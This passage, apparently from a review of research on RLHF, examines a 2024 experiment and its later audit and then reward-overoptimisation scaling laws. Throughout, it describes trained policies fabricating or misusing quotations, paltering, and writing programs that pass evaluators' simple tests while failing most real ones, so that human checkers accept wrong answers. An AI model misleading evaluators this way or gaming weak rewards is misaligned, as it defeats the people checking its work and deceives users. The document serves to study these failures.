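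The baselines can be used to check this estimate. Both reading setups started from the same initial policy, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. That policy had not yet undergone RLHF, so the 5.7-point gap, which is slightly smaller than one standard error, comes from the choice of questions and from chance.

The true standard error could be smaller or larger than 6.8 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives separate formulas for comparisons in which two models answer the same questions. Some wrong options are tempting whichever policy argues for them, so verdicts on the two policies' answers are probably positively correlated across questions. Accounting for this would lower the standard error, to about 5.7 points if the correlation were 0.3.

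Repeated measurements have the opposite effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 6.8 were 40% too small, the correct figure would be about 11.4. The intervals for the two reading rewards would then barely exclude zero, and the programming interval would include it. The largest corrections, which can more than triple the standard error according to *evalci* (2026), apply when researchers sample several answers to the same question from one model. The main concern in this experiment is repeated judgments by the same people, since only ten students did all the programming evaluations.

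An evaluator who is lenient towards every answer does little damage to the comparison, because the leniency raises the false positive rate both before and after training. An evaluator whom the trained policy fools unusually easily could distort it more. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing each evaluator's error rate on the policies before and after training. In the reading task, the error rate was higher on the trained policy for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. In programming, it was higher for nine of the ten evaluators. Paired t-tests of whether the average change per person could plausibly be zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. A few gullible evaluators therefore did not produce the reading results, but the evidence for programming is weaker.

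The approval rates are less certain than the false positive rates. With 250 questions, a change in approval has a standard error of about 4.5 points, before counting any precision lost to the reweighting. The rise of 6.0 points under the task-specific reward is only 1.3 times the standard error, so chance could explain it. The rise of 9.4 points is about twice the standard error, and the rise of 14.3 points is about three times.

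These calculations account for the choice of questions and people, but not for chance variation between training runs. Wen and colleagues report results for one trained policy per reward, and another run with the same reward might have produced a more or less persuasive policy.

### Whether false positives explain the extra errors

Under the task-specific reward, evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6 points, while approval rose by only 6.0. The two would have risen equally if accuracy had stayed the same and evaluators had only accepted more wrong answers, so something else must have contributed to the rise in errors.

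The identities for approval and error separate the two kinds of mistake. Writing Δ for the change in a quantity, in points:

extra wrong answers accepted = (Δapproval + Δerror − Δaccuracy) / 2

extra right answers rejected = (Δerror − Δapproval + Δaccuracy) / 2

Both are shares of all answers, and together they make up the change in the error rate. Taking "nearly flat" accuracy as no change at all gives:

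| Training reward | Rise in error rate | From wrong answers accepted | From right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 15.6 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Reading, general | 7.4 | 9.3 | −1.9 |
| Programming | 14.4 | 14.4 | under 0.1 |

False positives therefore account for about 70% of the extra errors under the task-specific reward. The rest come from correct answers that evaluators now rejected. The published false positive rate gives nearly the same result. If about 48% of answers are wrong, a 24.1-point rise in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept adds 11.6 points to the error rate, 4 points less than the total increase.

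Small changes in accuracy can't explain the gap. For false positives to account for all of it, accuracy would have had to fall by 9.6 points, to around 42%. That would be well below chance, and too large a drop to describe as nearly flat.

The task-specific reward may have damaged the evaluators' judgement in both directions, by making wrong answers more convincing and right answers less so. Right answers may have become less convincing because the trained policy also invented evidence for them, and evaluators who noticed rejected them. But this second effect is uncertain. Acceptance of right answers fell by about 9 points, which is only about 1.3 standard errors if the estimate is based on about 100 questions that the policy answered correctly both before and after training.

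In programming, the extra mistakes were almost entirely wrong programs that students accepted. With the general reward model, accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points. Evaluators also rejected slightly fewer right answers than before, partly because there were fewer of them, so the error rate rose by only 7.4 points.

### Effort and confidence

The records of the evaluators' work show no sign that they tried less hard with the trained policy's answers, which could have explained their extra mistakes. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes for both policies. Students spent an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained policy and 540 on one from the initial policy. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained policy's programs, and those tests were more varied.

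These checks rule out laziness, but the time limit restricts what else they can show. Students used 90% of their ten minutes on the initial policy's programs, and the readers used all of their time. If the trained policy's answers took twice as long to check, the recorded times could hardly have shown it. The experiment also can't show how many of the extra mistakes evaluators would have avoided with another half hour.

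The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. After RLHF, evaluators on the reading task more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to vouch for any program completely. The pay scheme supports this explanation, because a student who chose 75% gave up money on average, though few of them may have worked out the odds. The students accepted wrong programs without fully trusting them, and in real use a programmer who is 75% sure may run more tests before relying on the code.

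### Training on true correctness

If the flawed rewards caused the effect, training with the true reward should remove most of it, so Wen and colleagues repeated the training that way. They gave the reading policy a point only for picking the correct option, and the programming policy a point only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Accuracy rose on both tasks this time. Approval rose slightly on one and fell on the other, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imitation rewards. This is evidence against the idea that PPO makes answers more persuasive whatever the reward. But the sample was small. The initial policy was wrong on only about half of the questions, so the comparison of false positives could include at most about 80 per task.

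The programming control used the same model, algorithm and problems as the main experiment, and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass to earn the reward. When the reward required passing all the tests, the policy improved and the students' confidence tracked correctness better. Accuracy barely changed when the reward required only the two simplest tests, and students accepted many more wrong programs. The policy could evidently learn to write more correct programs, so inability alone does not explain the flat accuracy. Zhang (2026) compared weak and strong tests in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and found almost no difference in accuracy, which suggests that the harm from weak tests depends heavily on the model and the training.

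The reading control is harder to interpret because the true reward does not depend on the argument, so training did nothing to keep the arguments persuasive. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The low false positive rate partly reflects how unconvincing the arguments were, even for correct picks. A fairer comparison would have used a reward that favored good arguments but could also detect false ones.

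Wen and colleagues take the gain in accuracy as a sign that their implementation of RLHF was correct. The gain does show that the algorithm could learn from a sound reward. But the true reward comes straight from the gold label, without a reward model, so this control could not have revealed that the reward models for the reading task were scoring answers without the passage.

### Limits that the study names

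The experiment covers two kinds of task and leaves out others, including open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to carry over, because human evaluators have weaknesses there too. Researchers can automatically check answers to both tested tasks, which made the measurement possible but also makes the tasks unlike much of what people ask a chatbot.

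The experiment also did not vary the evaluators' skill. All the readers were experienced native speakers and all the programmers knew Python, so the results can't show whether the trained policies would mislead experts less often or novices more often. The time limits of three and ten minutes allowed a serious attempt but not a full check.

Finally, the evaluators could give only an overall verdict on each answer. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether evaluators would be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback, such as comments on individual parts of an answer.

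## How the wrong answers and programs changed

Evaluators in the 2024 experiment wrote a short reason for each verdict, and Wen and colleagues also recorded the students' test inputs. The researchers used both to work out how people caught the initial policy's mistakes and why the same checks failed after RLHF.

### Evidence and logic in the reading arguments

Evaluators didn't have time to read the whole passage, but they could check whether an argument's evidence supported its conclusion and whether the argument contradicted itself. Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers often failed one of these checks.

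Both policies made up evidence. The initial policy's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and one evaluator complained that some of its evidence for answer B supported answer A. In these cases, the made-up evidence looked relevant and was more convincing after RLHF. Wen and colleagues do not report how often either policy made up evidence, so it is unclear whether this became more common.

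Their main example is the open-access case mentioned earlier. The question was what redirecting funds could do for these journals, which are free to read. The right answer was that it could improve the publications, but both policies selected the option that publishers would have more money. The initial policy's argument was that publishers who stop charging readers can spend "the money they would have made from subscriptions", which is money they would no longer receive. The trained policy's argument opened with a long quotation containing the statistics that persuaded the evaluator. The quotation cites a 2006 study by Houghton and Sheehan for the estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one, and a 2008 study by Kiley for a predicted gain of $25.8 million a year for Australia.

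Wen and colleagues are only partly right to call these statistics fabricated. The part about Houghton and Sheehan matches the opening of a chapter in Suber's *Open Access* almost word for word, including both dollar figures. The quotation then departs from the book, whose next sentence mentions neither Kiley nor GDP and instead describes an Australian study that put the benefits at 51 times the costs.

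Even the real figures don't support the answer, because a gain for the national economy is not income for publishers. An evaluator who looked up the start of the quotation would have found it in the chapter, and the wrong answer would have seemed better supported. The useful part of the chapter comes a dozen pages later, where Suber discusses redirecting subscription money and lists higher quality among the benefits.

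Real quotations also misled an evaluator on a question about *The Blue Tower* (Smith, 1958), a story in which beings called Belphins govern the Earth. The right answer was that Belphins are robots, but both policies answered that they are an alien race. The initial policy quoted a character who says that everybody is happy, and an evaluator noticed that this had nothing to do with robots. The trained policy quoted a Belphin who says "We come from beyond the stars." That is only what the Belphins say about themselves, and another character later repeats a rumour that they are robots. The trained policy also claimed that Belphins breathe different air from humans, although the character who repeats the rumour says they breathe the same air. The evaluator who read the trained policy's answer wrote that its argument "provides the evidence needed".

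Contradictions are the easiest flaw to find because the reader doesn't need the passage to spot them. In one case, the initial policy's argument supported answer A in detail and then supported answer B, so the evaluator rejected it. The trained policy's argument supported the same wrong option throughout, and the evaluator accepted it. When an argument doesn't contradict itself, the reader has to compare it with the passage, which takes much longer.

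Reasoning errors also became harder to spot. One question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The right answer is that hybrid journals keep some articles behind a paywall. The initial policy called hybrid journals a mix of "gold" and "green" open access, and an evaluator objected that a mix of both couldn't be the difference. The trained policy wrote that hybrid journals let authors pay for open access and so use green practices, while full journals let authors pay for open access and so use gold ones. The evaluator found "reasonable logic" in this, even though the answer draws two different conclusions from the same premise.

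The mistake is a wrong definition, though Wen and colleagues call it a causal fallacy. Suber uses "green" for articles in online repositories and "gold" for articles in journals, so paying a journal is never green. A reader who didn't know the terms could follow every step without noticing the mistake.

### Three ways of checking a program

RLHF made three of the students' ways of checking a program less useful. They often began by scanning the code for places where an unusual input would make it crash. They could also read the program to follow its logic, or run it on their own inputs.

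In one case, a student rejected the initial policy's program because it contained `l[ind+1]`, which reads the next item in a list and crashes when there isn't one. The trained policy's program for the same problem had no such line. It was still wrong, but it passed both tests the student wrote.

In another case, the program had to decide whether a cinema clerk could give everyone in a queue their change. The initial policy's program looked one and two places back in the queue without checking that anyone was there. Evaluators were right to reject it, but they did so because they expected it to crash. In Python, position −1 means the last item in a list, so the code would normally read the wrong person's banknote instead. The trained policy's program checked that there was a position two places back before reading it. This program was also wrong, although it looked more careful and passed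 five tests.

Scanning for suspicious lines works only if wrong programs tend to contain them. Training probably removed some of these lines, because a program that crashes on a simple test gets no reward.

When scanning turned up nothing, the student evaluators could try to follow the program's logic. This is easier when the code is divided into helper functions, small named pieces that each do one job. In the pair of programs that Wen and colleagues discuss most, the initial policy's program made its main decision in a short function called `check`, where evaluators quickly found the error. The trained policy's program had no helper functions, and its loops and if-statements were nested inside one another. The evaluators couldn't follow this code, so they relied on tests. They accepted the program because it passed all the tests they wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set, compared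 with 58.3% for the initial policy's program.

Three other published pairs also come with pass rates:

| Full tests passed by the initial program | Full tests passed by the trained program | How evaluators caught the initial program | Evaluators' tests passed by the trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 26.8% | Error in a helper function | All |
| 58.1% | 32.6% | Missing condition, found by reading | 3 of 3 |
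| 34.2% | 44.7% | First test | 3 of 3 |
| 0% | 26.8% | First test | 4 of 4 |

One of the figures in the first row may be a mistake, because no set of 100 or fewer tests can give both 58.3% and 26.8%, and the problems had 34 tests on average. The second row shows the same reversal with rates that are possible, since 25 and 14 passes out of 43 tests would give them exactly.

The evaluators' tests tended to be simple, like the two that determined the reward. If they had been a random sample of the full set, a program with a 26.8% pass rate would have passed three in a row only about 2% of the time. The policy never saw the evaluators' tests in training. Wen and colleagues suggest it may have learned to predict them, but it may have learned only to handle easy inputs correctly, which would be enough to pass.

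### Counts and chosen cases

Wen and colleagues measured the readability of the incorrect programs by counting helper functions and calculating cyclomatic complexity, a 1976 measure of the number of independent paths through a program. For a single function, it is the number of decision points, such as if-statements and loops, plus one. Code with no decision points scores 1, and a function with one loop and two simple if-statements scores 4. Each test follows only one path, so five tests can cover at most five independent paths.

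After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher complexity. These measurements are stronger evidence of a general change than a few examples would be, but Wen and colleagues don't report whether the less readable programs were the ones that students wrongly accepted. The reward depended only on running the programs, so code got no extra reward for being hard to read. The change in style may have been a side effect, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that a limit on program length contributed to it.

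Everything else comes from cases that Wen and colleagues chose as illustrations. These cases show ways a check could fail, but not how much of the 18- to 24-point rise in false positives each one explains. Wen and colleagues report no counts of contradictions, false quotations or risky lines of code before and after training.

Neither the counts nor the cases show that the model represents its answers as false. Wen and colleagues write that it "fabricates" evidence and "hacks" tests, but these words describe the output and its effect on people. A model that had learned to attach a plausible quotation to whichever option it picked would produce the same arguments. In the reading task, Chandna and colleagues found that training cut most passages so short that the model could only guess, so it would not have known which answers were wrong. In the programming task, a correct program earned the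 same reward as one that worked only on easy inputs, so the model could earn that reward without distinguishing between them.

### Features that make people accept wrong answers

The published pairs differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which feature persuaded the evaluators. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolate some of these features, but most compare ways of presenting an answer rather than models before and after RLHF.

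An explanation alone can make a wrong answer more acceptable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI model. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when an explanation came with them. But when the explanation contradicted itself, they relied on wrong answers less than when there was no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the evidence for this second finding is limited, but it still supports the idea that a policy becomes more misleading when it stops contradicting itself.

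Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve. They conclude that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their figures are less clear-cut. The published accuracy and recall imply that participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% and 58%. Most of the extra acceptance was of right answers, and the five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be due to chance, since each group gave only about 100 verdicts on them. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, participants accepted 47% of wrong answers.

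Persuasive wording seems to add little to the effect of having an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people who predicted students' grades or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o, whose explanations were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, but the style made no meaningful difference to how accurate people were. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive styles may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

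Confidence may matter more in free-form argument. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI-written messages were longer, expressed more conviction and hedged less than those of paid human persuaders. Length or complexity alone did not explain the AI messages' success, and the study suggests that it works in combination with confident framing.

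The evidence on length is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found that people caught an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. That study had 24 participants and only seven wrong answers, so one unusually easy error among the medium-length answers could have produced much of the difference.

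Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached relevant links, random links or no links to its answers. Both kinds of links raised people's trust in the answers, but random links raised it less. People checked the links for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. The study measured stated trust and didn't test whether people accepted more wrong answers.

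Kim and colleagues tested this and found that people relied on wrong answers less when they came with clickable sources, so checkable evidence sometimes protects people. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly found that explanations built on extracts from the evidence did not make people rely more on an AI fact-checker's mistakes, but it cautions that this may not hold for longer or more complex documents. Those would include the passages in the 2024 reading task.

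*Machine Bullshit* (2025) connects some of these features to training. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and did more "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). The Belphin's remark about the stars is an example of paltering, and a reader who checks only whether the quotation is genuine will miss it.

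## The re-examination of the 2024 experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to build on the 2024 study by repeating its training with AI feedback in place of human feedback. They started by running the published code for the reading task, and it reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter almost every time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. A model that based its answers on the passages would not do this, so they went through the code to find the cause.

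The audit began in 2024, during Fluri's internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The critics shared initial results with the study's first author late that year and further results in June 2025. Chandna and colleagues published the audit on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, together with a reply from the original team. They submitted a revised version to the blog track of ICLR 2026, where reviewers assess posts about existing research, including its reproducibility. The track's index dates the published version 27 April 2026 (ICLR, 2026).

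The conference version leaves out the reply and makes a slightly stronger claim. In both versions, the critics admit that their re-runs are only partial evidence, but in the later one they add that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the study's conclusions. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment is poor evidence of how much that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

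### Passages that the models never saw

Neither reward model received any part of the passage that a question was about. The task-specific model learned to predict people's verdicts from the question, the two options and the argument alone. The code also left the passage out when it used the general model to score the policy's answers. Without the passage, a reward model can't check whether a quotation is real, so it can only reward arguments that resemble the ones people liked.

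The scores may still have been informative at first. The arguments in the task-specific training data came from people and models who could consult the passage, and the right answer is probably easier to argue for well, so how good an argument sounded may have been some clue to whether its answer was right. It stops being a clue once a policy learns to write equally good arguments for either option.

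The policy received part of the passage, but the training code cut the text after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but that limit is about 8.5 times the length the code kept.

To test whether the remaining text was enough, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with the full and shortened passages. It had to choose an answer from the full passage, then decide whether the shortened one was enough to reach that answer unambiguously. It judged the shortened passage insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly from the full passages, so it could apparently follow the texts, but the critics don't report that any humans checked its judgments of sufficiency. The insufficiency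 rates are about what one would expect if the evidence for an answer were equally likely to be anywhere in a passage. But "unambiguously" is a strict standard, and a shortened passage that doesn't meet it can still make one option look more likely.

A policy that answered perfectly whenever the text contained enough information, and guessed the rest of the time, would be 56% to 57% accurate. The initial policy was at about 52%, so even ideal training could have added only about five points, unless the policy also used weaker clues. The flat accuracy in the reading task is therefore very weak evidence that RLHF favours persuasion over correctness.

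The reading policy could probably have become more accurate, though, because its accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues trained it on true correctness. That run seems likely to have used the same shortened passages. If it did, the shortening can't fully explain why accuracy stayed flat in the main runs. The rest would have to be due to the reward models, which couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

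The missing text may also explain the repeated letters. The starting checkpoint included with the code chose "B" 88.5% of the time before PPO, which the original team had not known. After PPO, the reproduced models gave a single letter about 98% of the time. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, such a policy scores about 50% regardless of the questions. It gives its usual letter and then argues for it, and a reward model that doesn't receive the passage has no basis for scoring a wrong answer lower.

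### What the 2024 paper disclosed

Chandna and colleagues write that the limited inputs are "not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper", and take this as a sign that they were bugs and not design choices. The statement is a little too strong, because Wen and colleagues list what each model received at each stage of training in an appendix table. For the task-specific reward model, the table lists the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument. Taken literally, this discloses that the reward model did not receive the passage.

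The paper's table lists the policy's input as "question, answer options", although the policy also received the start of the passage. Most readers would have assumed that the table left the passage out to save space. The table doesn't mention that the passage was shortened, and the main text describes passages of about 5,000 tokens without saying that the policy saw only a fraction of them. The critics are right that a reader could not have worked out the actual setup from the paper.

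It is harder to say whether the cuts were a bug or a choice. A function in the code shortens the passage, so somebody wrote that step on purpose, presumably to fit the model and the available memory. But the original team may have overlooked its effect on the questions, since they hadn't noticed how often their own checkpoint answered "B".

### Cut-off problems and programs

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code limited prompts to 384 tokens and programs to another 384. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every problem description and checked whether it was still there after truncation. They put the share of prompts that lost text at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% where they describe the test.

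They also worried that some reference solutions were too long for the output limit. The published code doesn't include the supervised fine-tuning stage, so it is unclear how the original team handled these. If the team shortened them, the initial policy may have learned to write incomplete programs. If it didn't, the policy may have learned to write programs that exceed the limit and fail.

The critics suggest two ways in which the limits could have made programs harder for students to evaluate. A program that runs past 384 tokens loses its ending and probably its reward, so training favours dense code. And when part of the problem is missing from the prompt, code that covers many possible cases may score better. These suggestions only loosely fit the measured changes in style. Pressure to save tokens could explain why wrong programs had fewer helper functions after training, but not why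 they had more decision points, which also use tokens. The extra decision points might come from guarding against requirements missing from the prompt, but nobody has tested whether the shortened prompts made the programs more complex.

The control run, which rewarded programs for passing every test and did improve accuracy, is a better guide to how much the token limits mattered. If both runs used the same limits, the limits alone can't explain why the students accepted so many more wrong programs when the reward required only two easy tests, though they could have made the effect larger.

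Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the programming effect, though they want more analysis before ruling that out. The reward in the programming task came from running the program, so there was no reward model that could have lacked information. The audit therefore leaves the programming result mostly intact, although that result is based on ten students and was already the least certain of the three.

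### Training again with the full passages

For the reading task, the critics also trained new policies. They worked only with the general reward model and made three main changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the whole passage.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama-2-7B.
- The policy reasoned first and gave its answer at the end, where the original had answered first. The reward model also got a new prompt, modelled on the 2024 debate study by Khan and colleagues.

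With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. Reward rose in both runs.

A final accuracy of 72% on two-option questions shows that the trained policy could use the passage. It is less clear how much of the 23-point gain, from 49%, came from choosing better between the options rather than from finishing more answers. The training curve starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and early in training some answers reached the length limit before they named an option. If the initial policy had left a fifth of its answers unfinished and got 61% of the others right, it would have scored 49%. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting point mainly to limited supervised fine-tuning.

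Besides restoring missing text, the new prompts added instructions. They tell the policy that a checker will mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model to distrust unverified quotations and give low scores to wrong answers. These instructions guard directly against invented quotations like the ones that persuaded evaluators in 2024. The critics took the idea from the debate study that had supplied the original verdicts, so it is a reasonable repair. But the usual RLHF recipe has no quotation checker, so the new run may make ordinary training look safer than it is.

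### Separating the missing text from the other changes

To test what the full passages contributed, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes. The policy received only the start of each passage, and the reward model received none of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance.

| | Passages cut or missing | Full passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Accuracy fell slightly | No run |
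| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stayed near chance | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the passages made a large difference to accuracy. The top row has a gap because Llama 2 can't process a full passage of average length. A run on short extracts chosen to contain the answer could have filled that gap, and would have shown how the missing text affected the original model with nothing else changed.

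The critics conclude that the reward hacking in the original training was "entirely due to" the missing text. They define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, and at least by that definition, their own ablation contradicts the conclusion. When they changed the model and the prompts but still cut the passages, the pattern disappeared, so missing text was not enough to produce it. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the new model or the new prompts made the difference, but argue that the original result is fragile either way.

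A lot depends on that definition. Accuracy in the original general-reward experiment fell by only 1.8 points, from a level barely above guessing. Accuracy that low has little room to fall, and chance may determine whether a small drop appears in a particular run.

Wen and colleagues claimed that the training reward and human approval rise without a matching improvement in correctness, which does not require accuracy to fall. The critics report that the reward increased in all of these runs, including the one in which the text was cut again, where accuracy hardly moved. That is reward hacking in the broader sense. Under this definition, the problem appears with both models when text is missing and goes away when the text is included. The critics' explanation fits the broader definition much better than their own narrow one. The broader definition also supports the original team, because it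 means that the failure was not specific to Llama 2.

None of the re-runs involved human evaluators. The critics argue that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, and they point out that the 2024 paper makes the same assumption. This sensibly explains how approval could rise without accuracy rising, but the false positive rate can also rise while a policy improves. At 72% accuracy, at most 28 answers in a hundred can be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 50 for the original policy. It is unknown whether people would find the remaining wrong answers more convincing than the mistakes the model made before training.

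The critics did not re-run the task-specific reward model, although it also lacked the passage and they expect it to have the same problem. They also did not train any new programming policies. Each run with full passages took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and they could do only one run at a time.

### The reply from the original team

In the reply that Chandna and colleagues included in their forum post, Wen and colleagues defend the flawed supervision as the premise of the study. They wanted to know how RLHF against a flawed judge affects human evaluators, so the judge had to have flaws. The training did not prompt the policy to mislead anyone, include fine-tuning examples of deception, or explicitly reward it. Wen and colleagues argue that if an exploitable reward were enough to make the outcome intentional, the label "intentional" would also apply to reward models trained on human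 preferences.

The 2024 team defends the missing passages as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. The evaluators in the experiment didn't have time to read a whole passage either. Two earlier debate studies had also given judges less information than the debaters had. The team defends the shortened passages by saying that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, including trlx, the library they used. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't.

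The critics' own experience supports the point that training a longer-context model takes a lot of computing power and effort. They report that training Llama 3.1 was "barely possible" on their eight GPUs and required manual tuning of several settings, although they also write that switching to a longer-context model would have been relatively easy, since Llama 3.1 came out a couple of months before the study did.

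The most persuasive part of the reply is that the human evaluators had the passage, while the reward model was not given it. A policy that had only learned to exploit a judge without the text might well have failed with readers who could look things up. It still convinced them, and the team can fairly say that nobody trained it to do that.

Still, even a hurried reader with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation and reject the argument if the words aren't there. The reward model doesn't have the passage and can't check, so the policy loses no reward by inventing evidence. The debate study by Khan and colleagues made up for the judges' lack of information in ways that the 2024 training did not. In some settings, a second debater argued for the other option, and a tool verified quotations.

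Time pressure on evaluators also doesn't justify giving the policy too little of the text. The usual worry about RLHF is that a model will know more than its evaluators and use this to win their approval. In the reading task, however, the policy usually didn't have enough text to know the answer itself. The study is therefore better evidence about models that bluff than about models that conceal what they know.

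### "Unintended" and "standard"

Chandna and colleagues think the reading experiments may be a case of intended sophistry, because the setup pushed the policy so strongly towards persuasion. That label fits badly with their argument that the missing text was a bug, since an effect caused by a bug is unintended.

The more of the setup the original team defends as deliberate, the less natural the result looks. In the paper, Wen and colleagues describe behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", in contrast to earlier work by Denison and colleagues, which they say used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". In the reply, they call the study a "model organism", a term for a model that researchers build to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. A reader of the paper would not have expected that the reward models in the reading task had no access to what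 the questions were about. The team concedes in the reply that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

"Unintended" seems accurate for all three setups, since nobody tried to produce misleading answers, but "standard" does not fit the reading task. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, which includes any passage the user asks about. The 2024 code removed the passage before scoring, and most developers would fix that if they noticed it.

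The setup does resemble a real situation in which a model reports on documents or events that its judges can't see. The results may carry over to that case, though a model that has read the documents could behave differently from one that is guessing. The programming task was closer to ordinary practice, because most prompts were complete and the weakness in the reward was based on observations of how students test programs.

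### What the audit leaves standing

None of this affects the verdicts of the 35 readers and ten students, who accepted more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. The comparison of false positives in the reading task is fair even if both policies picked their options out of habit, because they argued for the same wrong options. The bugs help explain why training produced such arguments, but readers with the passage in front of them still believed more of them.

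The human results may support the critics' explanation in one respect. Under the task-specific reward, evaluators may have accepted fewer right answers after training, perhaps because they noticed invented evidence. A policy that had the full text could have quoted real evidence instead.

The reading results no longer support the step from "these outputs misled people" to "ordinary RLHF produces such outputs". Testing that step would require showing people answers from a corrected pipeline. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, and the original team does not seem to have replied further. The human evaluation would be fairly cheap, and Chandna and colleagues have already done the training, which is the expensive part. Judging 250 answers from before training and 250 from after would take 25 hours at three minutes each, and at the 2024 rates the evaluators would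 earn between $750 and $1,500.

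## How the effect grows during training against AI judges

Wen and colleagues had people judge answers only from before and after RLHF, so their results can't show whether the false positive rate climbed steadily, jumped early and levelled off, or was still rising when training stopped. Having people judge answers throughout training would be expensive. An AI judge can score every answer at every step for very little money, and on school mathematics a program can check each final number against the answer key. Most of the evidence on how the false positive rate changes during training therefore comes from policies trained against AI judges. The next section covers people's accuracy across training rounds.

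### The overoptimisation law

The best-known curve of this kind comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human evaluators. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold reward.

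The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

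Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), then found that it still fit the data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered much less, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not raise it at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early.

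The reinforcement learning formula has since turned out to fit other methods. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), it also describes win rates, with GPT-4 picking the winner, for policies that learn straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

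σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), spending more KL buys nothing that the data can support. More data helps very slowly because of the logarithm. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset would raise √(log M) by less than 3%.

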